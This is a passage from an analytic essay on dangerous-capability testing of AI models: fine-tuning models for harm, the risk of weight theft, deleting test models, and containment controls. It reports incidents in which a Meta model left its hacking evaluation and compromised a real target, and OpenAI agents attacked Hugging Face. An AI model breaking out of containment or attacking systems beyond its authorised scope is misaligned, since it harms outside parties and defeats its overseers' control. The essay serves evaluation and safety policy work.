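The best reason to stop at testing a helpful-only model is that most people who might misuse a closed model can't train it. This reason is weaker when the developer sells fine-tuning, because an adversary can then train the model without having its weights. Casper and colleagues note that some of the studies that elicited harmful behaviour by fine-tuning used the developers' own fine-tuning services. A company that sells no fine-tuning can more reasonably stop at helpful-only tests, provided it can defend its estimate of the chance that its weights will be stolen.

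That defence makes the capability test depend on computer security. Meta says it has a strategy to prevent tampering with and theft of its weights, and OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, and restricts access to them. The elicitation gap for someone who holds the weights has little practical effect while these protections work, but if the weights are stolen, the published score becomes too low. A developer could make this clear by reporting the helpful-only result as an estimate for adversaries without the weights.

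Even a developer that is sure of its security has some reason to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Testing how far fine-tuning can raise a closed model's dangerous capabilities therefore gives a rough, early estimate of what the public may be able to do with an open model about a year later. The open model may have different strengths, but governments and laboratories would have some warning.

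### The hazard of the test model

Someone could steal a model trained for harm, or an employee could misuse it. It would be more useful to a criminal than the helpful-only version, since the developer would already have done the difficult work. Helpful-only models pose some of the same risk because they follow instructions from whoever controls them, but task-specific fine-tuning also makes a model better at the harmful task.

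The model might also cause damage during the test, even if no one steals it. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta after the company disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a hacking evaluation and compromised a real target. She questioned how Meta contains its models during such tests and how it authorises weaker safeguards. Anthropic now rates the catastrophic risk from misalignment as low instead of very low, and attributes its greater uncertainty to recent incidents in hacking evaluations.

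The Muse Spark incident also supports the case for stronger elicitation. Less than four weeks before the disclosure, Meta published a report showing that the model succeeded in 0.8% of single attempts on ExploitGym, which requires working attacks on known software flaws, and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, which tests long hacking operations. It also solved 92.9% of Cybench, and Meta had not ruled out a high level of danger. The real target may have been much easier to attack than the targets in the two harder benchmarks. Still, someone who read only the two low scores might have thought strict containment unnecessary.

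OpenAI's controls on Astra show what safer testing might involve. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI tightened its rules for training and testing. It now monitors Astra-class models whenever they are used with tools and alerts people who can stop the work. It also paused projects that did not meet the new requirements. Similar controls could make a harmful test model safer to use, but they would raise the cost of each run. Any flaw in them would also matter more with a model trained to break out of systems.

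One suggestion is that developers keep no permanent helpful-only model. They would train the models they use internally to be helpful while still resisting misuse, then fine-tune a copy for a particular dangerous-capability test and delete the copy's weights afterwards. Supporters see a permanent helpful-only model as a security risk, because a powerful model that obeys any instruction could help a few insiders seize control of a company or a country.

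Deleting the model would give a thief much less time to steal it. If the chance of theft were 0.1% a month (an invented figure), a developer that kept the model for two years would run a risk of about 2.4%, while one that deleted it after two weeks would run a risk of about 0.05%. Deletion would not reduce the risk of an accident during those two weeks, when the model is trying to complete dangerous tasks.

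The training data would also remain after the test. Someone who stole the ordinary model and a small set of excellent demonstrations could repeat the fine-tuning cheaply, so the developer would have to protect or delete the data. If it deleted both the data and the fine-tuned model, outside reviewers could not check the result, and the developer would have to start again when better scaffolds appeared. Keeping the data encrypted and separate from the weights would make a repeat test possible, although a second training run might produce a somewhat different score.
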